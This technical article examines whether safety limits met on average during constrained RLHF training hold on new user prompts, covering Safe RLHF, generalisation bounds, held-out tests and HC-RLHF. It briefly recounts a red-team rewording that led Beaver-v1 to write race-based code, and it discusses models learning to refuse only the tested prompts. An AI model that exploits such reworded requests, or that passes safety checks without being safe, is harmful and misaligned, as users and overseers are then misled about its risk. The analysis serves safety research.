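# Does a Safety Constraint Met in Training Hold for New Prompts?

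## What the training constraint says and which prompts it covers

Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (constrained RLHF) trains a language model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score below a limit. A second model, trained on people's judgements, produces the score. Developers choose a finite set of training prompts, and the limit applies to the average over that set. Other people write the prompts once the model is in use, and the training procedure does not ensure that these resemble the ones the developers chose.

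In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied the widely used method of that name to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Beaver-v1, with a limit of zero on its average harm score. Their training curve shows the average meeting the limit. Members of the team then attacked the model. It gave no harmful response when they asked it directly to judge people by race, but when they asked for a Python program that takes a person's race as input and decides whether that person is a good government official, it wrote the program. The team collected attacks like this one because they exposed weaknesses that the original prompts had missed. The harmful program does not contradict the training result, because an average over several thousand prompts can be below zero regardless of how the model responds to a prompt unlike any of them. It remains unclear how far a developer can predict such a response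 from the average.

### RLHF and constrained decision processes

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the three stages of ordinary RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and use these preferences to fit a reward model, which scores any response with a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the first-stage model.

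A single reward number has to represent everything people want, but helpfulness and safety often conflict. A constrained Markov decision process keeps them separate. In a plain Markov decision process, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit on that cost. For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, and each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. Safe RLHF assigns reward and cost only at the last token, so each response gets one reward score and one cost score.

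*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write the limit. One of the most popular requires the expected total cost to stay at or below a threshold, where the expectation is over the agent's random actions and its random starting state. A much stricter one requires the cost to stay below the threshold at every step with probability one. A language model's starting state is the prompt, so an expected-cost limit always refers to a particular distribution of prompts, and the same model may have a different expected cost on another distribution.

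### How Safe RLHF enforces the limit

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, and ran their procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, paid annotators first marked every response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. The annotators then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can differ. If someone wants to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed reply ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

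The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train the cost model. It needs both, because a ranking only puts responses in order, while a limit needs a fixed point on the scale. Write c(x, y) for the cost of response y to prompt x. Let s be +1 for a response that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a pair in which annotators ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂, training minimises

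−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x, y₂)).

The first term pushes the cost of y₁ above the cost of y₂. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, so that zero separates unsafe from safe. When Dai and colleagues fitted an ordinary preference model without these two label terms, it predicted only 55.4% of the safety labels correctly, and they could find no usable threshold on its scale.

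The reinforcement learning stage then maximises average reward while holding average cost at or below a limit. The limit was 0 for Beaver-v1 and −3 for the two later models. Each round used a newly trained cost model, so −3 in round two is not strictly comparable to −3 in round three.

To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the cost. Each update moves the language model towards higher reward minus λ times cost, and then the multiplier itself changes:

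ln λ′ = ln λ + α · λ · J.

Here λ′ is the new value, α is a step size, and J is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.01 (the values at the start of the first round) and average cost is 2 points over the limit. Then λ grows by about 2% in that step, and it keeps growing until the average is back within the limit. Once average cost drops below the limit, J turns negative, λ shrinks, and helpfulness regains weight. Because λ responds only to the average, it keeps falling even if cost rises on a handful of prompts, as long as the average stays under the limit.

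This procedure does not guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. The value of J comes from a moving average of cost scores during training, which includes scores from slightly older versions of the model. Huang and colleagues add that alternating updates of this kind are often unstable and may not converge. To measure the final model's average cost on the training prompts, a developer has to sample new responses from it and score them.

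Later papers still use this formulation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the multiplier rule and the moving average to multimodal models, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the Safe RLHF objective as the standard one for constrained RLHF.

### From every response to an average

Dai and colleagues did not begin with an average. Their equation 7 requires

c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x from D and every response y from the model,

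where D is the distribution of prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. This is close to the strict, probability-one form in the survey by Wachi and colleagues. Dai and colleagues gave it up because guaranteeing the safety of all potential responses is, in their words, "not straightforward using RL methods". There is a more basic obstacle too. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every string of tokens some probability, so training can make a harmful response very rare but cannot rule it out.

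Equations 8 and 9 put an expectation in its place:

E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

with x drawn from D and y from the model. The constant d is the developer's to set, and the limit on average cost is −d. Dai and colleagues describe d as a control on the probability of harmful responses. Raising d will usually push that probability down, but the link is loose, since the inequality limits the mean of a score and leaves open what share of responses lies above zero.

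Several groups have since tried to recover some of what was lost in the change. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, return to a separate constraint for each training example, each with its own multiplier. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs relative to a reference model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists another variant, HC-RLHF, which replaces the expectation with a high-confidence guarantee. These variants affect how strict the limit is, not which prompts it covers. Even equation 7, the strictest version in *Safe RLHF*, covers only prompts that D can produce.

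### The training prompts

Safe RLHF used the same prompts to collect the annotators' labels and to run the reinforcement learning. In the first round, they came mainly from open-source safety datasets, including dialogues that Anthropic published in 2022 from red-teaming, which means writing prompts on purpose to make a model misbehave. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept only the first question of each dialogue for *BeaverTails*, a sibling dataset that Safe RLHF also drew on. The average prompt there has 13.61 words, and the people who wrote these questions meant them to be provocative and deceptive.

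Dai and colleagues sort their prompts into four types: prompts unrelated to safety, "solved" safety-related prompts, "unsolved" safety-related prompts, and prompts from the team's own red-teaming. "Solved" appears to mean that the current model already responds safely. The red-teaming began before the second round because, according to an earlier version of the paper (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the model had by then solved most of the existing safety-related prompts and the team wanted to keep the mix balanced.

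| Round | Unrelated to safety | Solved | Unsolved | Own red-teaming | Total | Safety-related share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,448 | 379 | 3,491 | 0 | 5,318 | 72.8% |
| 2 | 1,480 | 1,449 | 1,500 | 464 | 4,893 | 69.8% |
| 3 | 1,501 | 2,471 | 942 | 636 | 5,550 | 73.0% |

The last two columns follow from the counts that Dai and colleagues report, with red-team prompts counted as safety-related. Safety-related prompts make up 71.9% of the three rounds combined. That share changes little between rounds, but unsolved prompts fall from 66% of the first round to 17% of the third.

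OpenAI's moderation tool flags a small share of ordinary chatbot traffic. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is a collection of one million conversations with 25 language models on a public website. The tool flagged at least one message in 5% of them, and it probably missed others. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared through public links. The same tool flagged 2.9% of the user messages in ShareChat, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat, a set of logs from a free chatbot service. People may well avoid sharing their worst conversations, so the true rate for those five chatbots could be higher than 2.9%.

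The toxic share is far higher on some services. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that a later public release of WildChat contains 3.20 million conversations after 1.54 million toxic ones were removed, so about a third of the full collection was toxic.

These figures measure slightly different things from the 72% in Safe RLHF. A moderation tool flags text that breaks a content rule, whereas "safety-related" describes what a prompt is about, so a polite question about weapons could be safety-related without being flagged. Still, the gap between 72% and 3 to 6% is too wide for definitions alone to explain.

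A large share of dangerous prompts is not a flaw in the training set. If the model has a lower cost on recipes and spreadsheet formulas than on questions about poison, ordinary traffic will have a lower average cost than the training prompts did. The concern is kinds of prompt that were rare or absent in training. Dai and colleagues list Safe RLHF's restriction to single-turn conversations among its limitations, while the conversations that Yan and colleagues collected average 4.62 turns and span 95 languages. Their typical user message is also much longer, at 135 tokens.

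### Deployment cost as a sum

Let P be the training prompt distribution, from which the training prompts are supposed to come, and let Q be the deployment prompt distribution, from which the prompts the model receives in use come. For a finished model, let c̄(x) be the average of c(x, y) over the responses y it samples for prompt x. The expected cost under P, C(P), is the average of c̄(x) over prompts from P, and C(Q) is the same average over prompts from Q. Let Ĉ be the average cost a developer measures using a few sampled responses to each of the n training prompts. The training constraint is Ĉ ≤ −d.

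Treating the training prompts as draws from P is an idealisation. Dai and colleagues reset the mix of prompts before each round, and their red-team prompts came from people looking for failures. Huang and colleagues define the distribution more narrowly, as the one induced by the prompt dataset. Under that definition, the constraint covers only the prompts in the dataset. We have reason to expect it to hold for a new prompt only if we treat the dataset as a sample from a larger distribution.

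Deployment cost now splits into three parts:

C(Q) = Ĉ + [C(P) − Ĉ] + [C(Q) − C(P)].

C(P) and Ĉ cancel on the right, so the equation holds for any model and any pair of distributions. The first term is the measured training cost. The first bracket is the gap from finite sampling, since training uses only n prompts from P and a few of the responses the model might write. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates these two sources of error for a related kind of training and finds that the error over prompts dominates. The second bracket is the gap from a changed distribution. Either bracket can be negative, in which case deployment goes better than training suggested. With invented numbers, a model with Ĉ = −3.2 meets a limit of −3. If the sampling gap is 0.2 and the distribution gap is 4, its expected cost in use is +1, which is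 on the unsafe side of zero.

Sampling more prompts from P reduces uncertainty about the sampling gap but doesn't change the distribution gap. To estimate the distribution gap, a developer needs prompts from Q or an assumption about how Q relates to P. One such assumption, which statisticians call covariate shift, is that c̄(x) is the same function under both distributions and only the frequency of each prompt differs. This holds as long as neither the language model nor the cost model changes after training. It helps little with a prompt outside the support of P, meaning one that P could never produce, because the value of c̄ at that prompt never entered the constraint.

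*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) is the closest precedent for this split. The paper divides the error of an RLHF objective into sampling error over prompts and responses, error from the learned reward model, and error from the way developers estimate the drift penalty. It includes a coefficient for a change of prompts, but that coefficient compares the prompts behind the reward model's labels with those used for evaluation, whereas the second bracket above compares the prompts of constrained training with those that users send.

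The sum leaves out two further gaps, because every term in it is an average of cost scores. The first is the gap between an average and any single prompt: C(Q) can be below the limit while c̄(x) is far above it for some x, because low scores on other prompts bring the average down. Hounie and colleagues observe that whether a model satisfies a requirement on a given input depends on how hard that input is and how well the training data represent it, so violations are likely to be concentrated among rare and difficult prompts.

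The second is between the cost score and harm. On test data from the same annotation effort, the three cost models of Dai and colleagues put between 84.5% and 95.6% of responses on the correct side of zero. The labels are also uncertain, since annotators for *BeaverTails* agreed with one another on the safe or unsafe label 81.68% of the time. A cost model's errors may also grow in use. Tang and colleagues show that their bound on a reward model's error loosens as prompts and responses move away from its training data, and the same reasoning applies to a cost model. An unfamiliar prompt can therefore raise both the chance of a harmful response and the chance that the cost model scores that response as safe.

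It therefore helps to measure the harm rate separately, as the share of responses that a stated judge, human or automatic, marks as harmful. The harm rate cannot be calculated from the expected cost alone. For example, an average cost of −3 is compatible with a harm rate of zero, but also with a harm rate of 20% if the remaining responses have low enough costs.

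## From a finite prompt set to new prompts of the same kind

Suppose for now that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so that P and Q are equal and the distribution gap is zero. Deployment cost can still exceed the limit, either because the trained model exceeds it on the training prompts or because the model stays within the limit on those prompts but exceeds it on new ones.

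### Whether the returned model meets the limit in training

Safe RLHF is a primal-dual method that alternates between updating the model (the primal variable) and updating the multiplier (the dual variable). The multiplier lags behind the average cost, so it peaks just as the cost comes back under the limit. The heavy penalty then drives the cost well below the limit, and the cost climbs again once the multiplier has shrunk.

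*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a simple game to show that these cycles need not die out. In its smallest version, x and y are single numbers and the solution is x = y = 0. Each step replaces x with x + αy and y with y − αx, where α is the step size. The pair circles the solution, and its distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) per step. With α = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% over 100 steps.

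Many guarantees for primal-dual training concern an average over iterates, the successive versions of the model, because the iterates can circle a solution while their average approaches it. Such a guarantee is of limited use to a developer who ships only one version. If half the iterates have an expected cost of −5 and half have −1, their average meets a limit of −3, but the last one may be at −1. To use the guarantee as it stands, the developer would have to store many versions and pick one at random for each prompt, which Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) call impractical in *AL-COLE*. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) includes a guarantee of this kind, but warns that the last iterate is not necessarily the best and that recovering a model that meets the constraints can be difficult. In its experiments, though, ordinary gradient steps did produce such models.

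Finding the ideal multiplier doesn't guarantee a model that meets the constraint either. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, point out that without convexity, several quite different models can be near-best for the same multiplier. The multiplier then determines only a blend of their constraint values, so any one of them may violate the constraint. The paper's measure of the possible violation, the closure-realization gap, is zero in well-behaved cases, but it is a property of the problem, so more data does not shrink it.

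Three papers from 2026 prove convergence for constrained RLHF, each under strong assumptions. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) gives convergence rates for two algorithms that learn directly from human comparisons, without a reward model. It assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin (Slater's condition) and that the policy has a separate parameter for every state-action pair, which no language model has. According to a later paper by Chen and colleagues, the method guarantees only that the constraint is met on average over training.

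Li and colleagues' optimistic primal-dual method reduces the cycling by updating the model and the multiplier, each using a prediction of the other's next value. They prove that the last iterate approaches the optimum at a geometric rate if training can choose any probability distribution over responses. Besides Slater's condition, the proof assumes bounded rewards and a starting model that gives every response at least some fixed probability p_min. For a real network with adjustable weights, the proof also assumes that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the model's log-probabilities, and that each update is nearly exact. The last iterate then reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on p_min and the update error. Since p_min cannot exceed one divided by the number of possible responses, it is tiny for all but very short responses. Because the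 optimum often lies exactly on the constraint's limit, a model near the optimum can still slightly exceed that limit.

The method changes one line of Safe RLHF, so that the multiplier update uses 2g_t − g_{t−1} instead of the current gradient g_t. Li and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models. Their version met the constraint, while the standard one ended with worse safety scores. However, they deliberately chose large steps to make the standard method unstable, including a multiplier step size of 0.5, compared with an initial 0.01 in Safe RLHF. The experiment shows that the correction helps when training is unstable, but not how often Safe RLHF is unstable at its usual settings.

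*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement that every version of the model must satisfy the constraints during training, including the slightly altered copies that the algorithm tests to estimate gradients. The algorithm adds to the reward a term proportional to the logarithm of the safety margin, which is the amount by which the model's average harmlessness exceeds the required minimum. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches zero, so updates near the boundary push the model back. The algorithm also limits each step so that no margin shrinks by more than half. With high probability, all the models it runs then stay strictly within the limits. The developer needs a starting model known to satisfy the constraints with some margin. The proof also assumes that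 near any boundary, some change to the parameters improves all the nearly violated constraints at once.

Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with a primal-dual method by Liu and colleagues on a 3-billion-parameter language model, using simulated human judgements. With the primal-dual method, 43.5% of iterates violated the constraint, judged by the estimated margin. On a small synthetic problem, the share was 66.6% with low noise and 68.9% with high noise. The new algorithm had no violations in either experiment, but it improved helpfulness less. On the language model, its helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the primal-dual method. But the language-model test trained only eight parameters. One term in the number of human judgements required grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies that term by 32.

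These proofs assume that the algorithm can average exactly over the prompt distribution or draw fresh prompts from it at each step. When training reuses a fixed list of prompts, the proofs cover only that list, and new prompts require a separate argument.

### Why the training average is optimistic

If a developer picks a model without looking at a set of prompts, the model's average cost on those prompts has expected value C(P) and is as likely to be too high as too low. Training breaks this symmetry because it searches for models with low measured cost. Some of those models have low expected cost, but others only do well on these prompts.

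Selection alone can make a measured harm rate too low. If 20 models all have a true harm rate of 5%, and each is measured on 200 prompts with independent errors, the lowest measured rate will be about 2.4% on average. A developer who picks that model and reports its score understates its harm rate by about half, even though every measurement was unbiased. Reinforcement learning does more than select a model. It adjusts the model's weights on the same prompts that are later used to compute the average harm rate, so the model can learn to refuse those prompts without learning to refuse similar ones.

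The constraint makes even a small bias matter. The multiplier shrinks whenever cost falls below the limit, so training tends to settle at a cost close to the limit. If a model's average cost is −3.02 on the training prompts and the limit is −3, its average on new prompts can be only 0.02 higher before it exceeds the limit.

### The uniform-convergence route

One way to bound the optimism is to bound the sampling gap for every model that training could have returned. The bound then covers the returned model, however training found it. Write Ĉ(θ) and C(P, θ) for the values of Ĉ and C(P) that belong to a particular model θ. Uniform convergence means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training prompts,

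|C(P, θ) − Ĉ(θ)| ≤ ζ(n, δ) for every model θ at once.

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure and ζ is a margin that shrinks as n grows. If the returned model has Ĉ(θ) ≤ −d, it follows that

C(P, θ) ≤ −d + ζ(n, δ).

So the model nearly satisfies the constraint on new prompts, exceeding it by at most ζ. Boero and colleagues prove this form of the result for constrained learning in general. Their theorem covers m constraints and the quality of the objective together, which lowers the overall confidence to 1 − (2m + 1)δ.

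The size of ζ comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extended to constraints. They call a class of models PACC learnable if enough data yields, with probability 1 − δ, a model whose objective is within ε of the best achievable under the constraints and whose average constraint values exceed their limits by at most ε. For bounded losses, they show that solving the constrained problem on the sample achieves this when the number of examples for each constraint is at least

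K · (v + log(1/δ)) / ε².

K is a fixed constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The complexity term v is the VC dimension of the model class, which is the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way. Except for K, this requirement is the same as for learning without constraints. Solving it for ε gives a margin of √(K(v + log(1/δ))/n).

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a constraint that must hold on every example. If a model satisfies the constraint on every training example, uniform convergence bounds the share of new examples on which the model violates it. The model may still violate it on a small share, since a finite sample cannot rule out rare exceptions.

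The margin is useless for a large language model because v, the VC dimension, grows with the number of parameters. Suppose v is about 7 billion for a 7-billion-parameter model, K is 1, and costs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the 5,318 prompts of Safe RLHF's first round, the margin is then above 1,100. No error can exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound is compatible with both good and bad behaviour on new prompts. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 700 billion prompts. The bound is so loose because it must hold for every model in the class, including one that refuses exactly the 5,318 training prompts and complies with everything else.

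A sharper bound has to rely on something more specific than the number of parameters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses the size, in bits, of a compressed description of the change that training made to the model. Restated for a harm rate, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true harm rate ≤ training harm rate + (1 + 1/√k) · √[(b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)],

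where b is the number of bits and k the number of responses sampled per prompt. With 5,318 prompts, δ = 0.1 and many responses per prompt, a 100-bit change has a margin of about 0.09 and a 1,000-bit change about 0.26. An ordinary adapter, a small set of extra weights for fine-tuning, might have 10 million parameters of 16 bits each. The margin is then about 100, which is useless again.

Very small adapters can nonetheless work well. The same paper first trains a large adapter and then teaches a much smaller one, with as few as one trainable number, to imitate it. The small adapters kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the large ones, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. The tasks were mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, so it is an open question whether a safety constraint survives such compression. *Towards a Theoretical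 Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives an error bound that shrinks as 1/√n, assuming that the training data cover the features of new prompts and responses well. An argument from a training average to new prompts needs a bound like one of these, calculated for the model in question.

### The held-out route

Testing the finished model on fresh prompts is much easier. If the developer stops changing the model before drawing the test prompts, the bound only has to cover that one model and needs no complexity term. The developer draws m prompts from P, samples one response to each with the settings users will get, and scores the responses. Three standard methods turn the scores into an upper bound on the true average.

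Hoeffding's inequality applies to any scores between two known numbers a and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≤ sample mean + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

With 4,000 fresh prompts and 90% confidence, δ is 0.1 and the square root is about 0.017, which is the margin for a harm rate, where a = 0 and b = 1. For costs between −20 and 20, the margin is 40 times as large, about 0.68. The model would then have to average −3.68 or lower on the test to show that its expected cost is at most −3. A cost model's scores have no natural limits, so the developer has to impose a range, and capping high scores changes the average being tested.

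The t-test replaces the range with the measured spread of the scores:

true mean ≤ sample mean + t · s / √m.

Here s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from Student's t distribution, about 1.28 in this example. If s is 5, the margin is only 0.10. However, the developer has to assume that the sample mean is approximately normally distributed. That is usually reasonable with thousands of scores, but rare extreme costs can make it inaccurate. If one response in 10,000 has an enormous cost, a test of 4,000 will miss it about two times in three, and s will not reflect it.

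For yes-or-no outcomes there is an exact method, the Clopper–Pearson bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use it to bound the chance of a harmful response to a single prompt, but the formula works equally well for one response to each of many prompts. If x of the m responses are harmful, the upper bound is the harm rate p at which x or fewer harmful responses would occur with probability exactly δ. If none are harmful, this becomes

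p = 1 − δ^(1/m),

which is about 0.058% for 4,000 prompts, or one response in roughly 1,700. Nazeri and colleagues give the two-sided version, which splits δ between an upper and a lower bound and would put the upper one at 0.075%.

| Test result on 4,000 prompts | Method | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful responses | Hoeffding | 1.7% |
| No harmful responses | Exact binomial | 0.058% |
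| 20 harmful responses (0.5%) | Hoeffding | 2.2% |
| 20 harmful responses (0.5%) | Exact binomial | 0.68% |
| Average cost −4, range −20 to 20 | Hoeffding | −3.32 |
| Average cost −4, standard deviation 5 | t-test | −3.90 |

The exact bound is far tighter for rare harms because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that a rate near zero varies little. However, errors by the judge that labels the responses also affect the measured harm rate, and none of these methods corrects for them.

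All three methods need independent prompts. Ten rewordings of one question provide less evidence than ten separate questions, and a test question that also appears in the training set does not count as new. Sampling more responses to each prompt cannot replace adding prompts, since Tang and colleagues show that, for a fixed model, part of the error margin depends only on the number of prompts. Sampling settings also affect the results. For one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0, where the model samples more randomly.

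### Reusing the test prompts

The complexity term disappears only if the choice of model does not depend on the test prompts. Similarly, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* drops its penalty for the size of the update when it uses a separate set of labelled examples, as long as the developer chose the model independently of that set.

If a developer keeps training new models and testing them on the same 4,000 prompts until one passes, the test's 90% confidence guarantee no longer covers the model that passes. Each model that is over the limit has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck. If ten such models each had exactly a 10% chance and their results were independent, the probability that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The actual probability may be lower because results on shared prompts are usually correlated.

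If the developer decides in advance to test at most ten models and learns only that each earlier one failed, it can correct for the repeated tests by testing each model at δ = 0.01 instead of 0.1. The chance that any unsafe model passes is then at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the Hoeffding margin for a harm rate rises only from 0.017 to 0.024.

This correction fails once the developer uses the failures to improve the next model, because the test prompts have then become training prompts. In the extreme case, the developer adds all 4,000 to the training set and the model learns to refuse them all. The exact binomial formula would still return 0.058%, but that figure would no longer bound the harm rate on new prompts. The developer needs either a fresh set of prompts or a bound that accounts for complexity.

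### HC-RLHF: a safety test built into training

HC-RLHF (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*) combines constrained training with a held-out test. It is based on Seldonian algorithms, which return a model only when there is enough evidence that it meets a limit set by the user. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these algorithms can certify the models they produce but cannot adjust a model that someone else has trained.

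The method first splits the prompts into a candidate set and a safety set. It trains one model, the candidate, on the candidate set, using a stricter constraint than Safe RLHF:

average cost + K(δ) × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The threshold τ corresponds to −d. The factor K(δ) combines two t-test margins, one for the training batch and one for the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues multiply the first by 4 and the second by 2. With a batch of 128 responses and 4,000 safety prompts, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, the candidate's training average then has to be about 2.5 points below τ. The training average tends to understate costs on new prompts, and this gap makes up for that. It improves the candidate's chance of passing the safety test, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

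The safety test then computes the t-test upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. If the bound is at or below τ, HC-RLHF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might use the original model instead.

The algorithm printed in the paper omits two details that the proof needs. First, it scores pairs (x, y) "in" the safety set without specifying where the response y comes from. The candidate model has to write y, because the proof treats the scores as unbiased estimates of that candidate's expected cost. If y were a stored response from the dataset, every candidate would get the same score. Second, the printed test compares the upper bound on raw cost with zero, but the paper defines a safe model as one whose expected cost minus τ is at most zero. The two agree only when τ = 0. With τ = −4, the printed test would accept a model whose upper bound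 is −1, even though a safe model's expected cost must be at most −4. The correct test either subtracts τ from each score or compares the bound with τ.

HC-RLHF can return an unsafe model only if the candidate's true expected cost is above τ but the upper bound is at or below τ, which means the bound is below the true cost. Because the safety prompts were not used to train the candidate, this happens with probability at most δ. The result holds however the developer trained the candidate, if the t-test's normality assumption holds. For bounded costs, Chittepu and colleagues offer a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality and does not assume normality. The cost model must also be independent of the safety set, or its scores on those prompts may not be typical.

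The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, and "No Solution Found" counts as safe, so fewer than 90% of the returned models may be safe. If a developer ran the procedure 100 times and every candidate was just over the limit, about ten would pass, and all ten would be unsafe. A developer who retrains after a failure and reuses the same safety set also loses the guarantee, for the reasons above.

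Chittepu and colleagues checked the failure rate with models based on Qwen2-1.5B, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. They ran 30 trials on training sets of 1,000 examples, resampled from a larger dataset, and found that none of the returned models was unsafe on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, the exact binomial method would give a 90% upper bound of 7.4% on the failure rate, within the permitted 10%. But the resampled datasets overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials include no example of the test rejecting an unsafe model.

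In a further experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, using Llama3.2-3B, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 safety examples. They trained one model per method and threshold and checked each on a large held-out set.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

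Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, so constrained training without a final test can return a model that exceeds its limit on new prompts of the same kind. Each cell in the table comes from a single run, so we can't tell from it how often this happens, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. HC-RLHF's extra caution did not make the Llama model less helpful. On 100 unseen prompts, an automatic judge preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness in 55% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30%.

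The thresholds in HC-RLHF are harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF, where safety-label terms in the cost model's training make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues dropped those terms and trained their cost model on harmlessness rankings alone. HC-RLHF can certify that expected cost is below τ, but someone still has to determine which τ corresponds to acceptable behaviour, for instance by measuring the harm rate on the same held-out responses.

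Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a stationary prompt distribution, meaning that P and Q are equal. They expect the guarantee to weaken if harmful prompts that were rare in training become more common, or if users reword their requests to avoid detection.

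## What a satisfied average can hide

If a developer had unlimited prompts from P, the sampling gap would disappear, and a model that met the constraint in training would also meet it under P. The model could still respond harmfully to some of those prompts every time.

### Compensation between prompts

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model that answers two prompts. One response has a cost of −10 and the other has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. The paper calls such a model "expected safe". A "critically safe" model has a cost of zero or less for every response it gives to every prompt in the dataset. Dai and colleagues started from this stricter requirement and then replaced it with an average.

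Peng and colleagues call this effect safety compensation. Safe RLHF encourages it because its single multiplier λ weights every unit of cost equally. Lowering the cost of a refusal from −10 to −15 counts as much as lowering the cost of a harmful response from +5 to 0. If the cost of refusals is easier to lower, the model can meet the limit by becoming stricter where it was already safe.

To test this, Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on several sets of prompts. On one set, the model's average cost was below the limit from the start, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did little to improve safety. In the last steps, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with a few when the training penalised each unsafe response. Peng and colleagues chose the sets by their starting averages to show this effect,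 so the experiment doesn't measure how common the effect is elsewhere.

### How much harm an average allows

An average limits the share of harmful responses only if costs have a floor. Suppose no response costs less than −B, and a share p of responses costs at least m. The other responses cost at least −B each, so the mean is at least p·m − (1 − p)·B. Solving for p gives a form of Markov's inequality:

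p ≤ (mean cost + B) / (m + B).

If no response scores below −20 and the mean is −12.5, up to 37.5% of responses (7.5/20) could score zero or higher, and up to 18.75% could score 20 or higher. These bounds can't be tightened without more information, since a model could score just above zero on almost 37.5% of responses and −20 on the rest. Real models can do much better than this worst case. Peng and colleagues measured an average of −12.50 for a Safe RLHF model on test prompts, and 9.4% of its responses scored above zero.

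The bound weakens quickly as the limit approaches zero. With a mean of −3, up to 85% of responses can score zero or higher, and with a mean of zero, which was the limit for Beaver-v1, all of them can. For example, a model that scores +1 on 95% of its responses and −19 on the other 5% has a mean of zero.

A lower floor also weakens the bound. With a mean of −12.5, increasing B from 20 to 40 raises the maximum share of harmful responses from 37.5% to 68.75%. A developer can impose a floor by raising every score below −B to −B before averaging. This makes the bound valid and limits how much a very safe response can offset a harmful one.

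### Harm concentrated in one group

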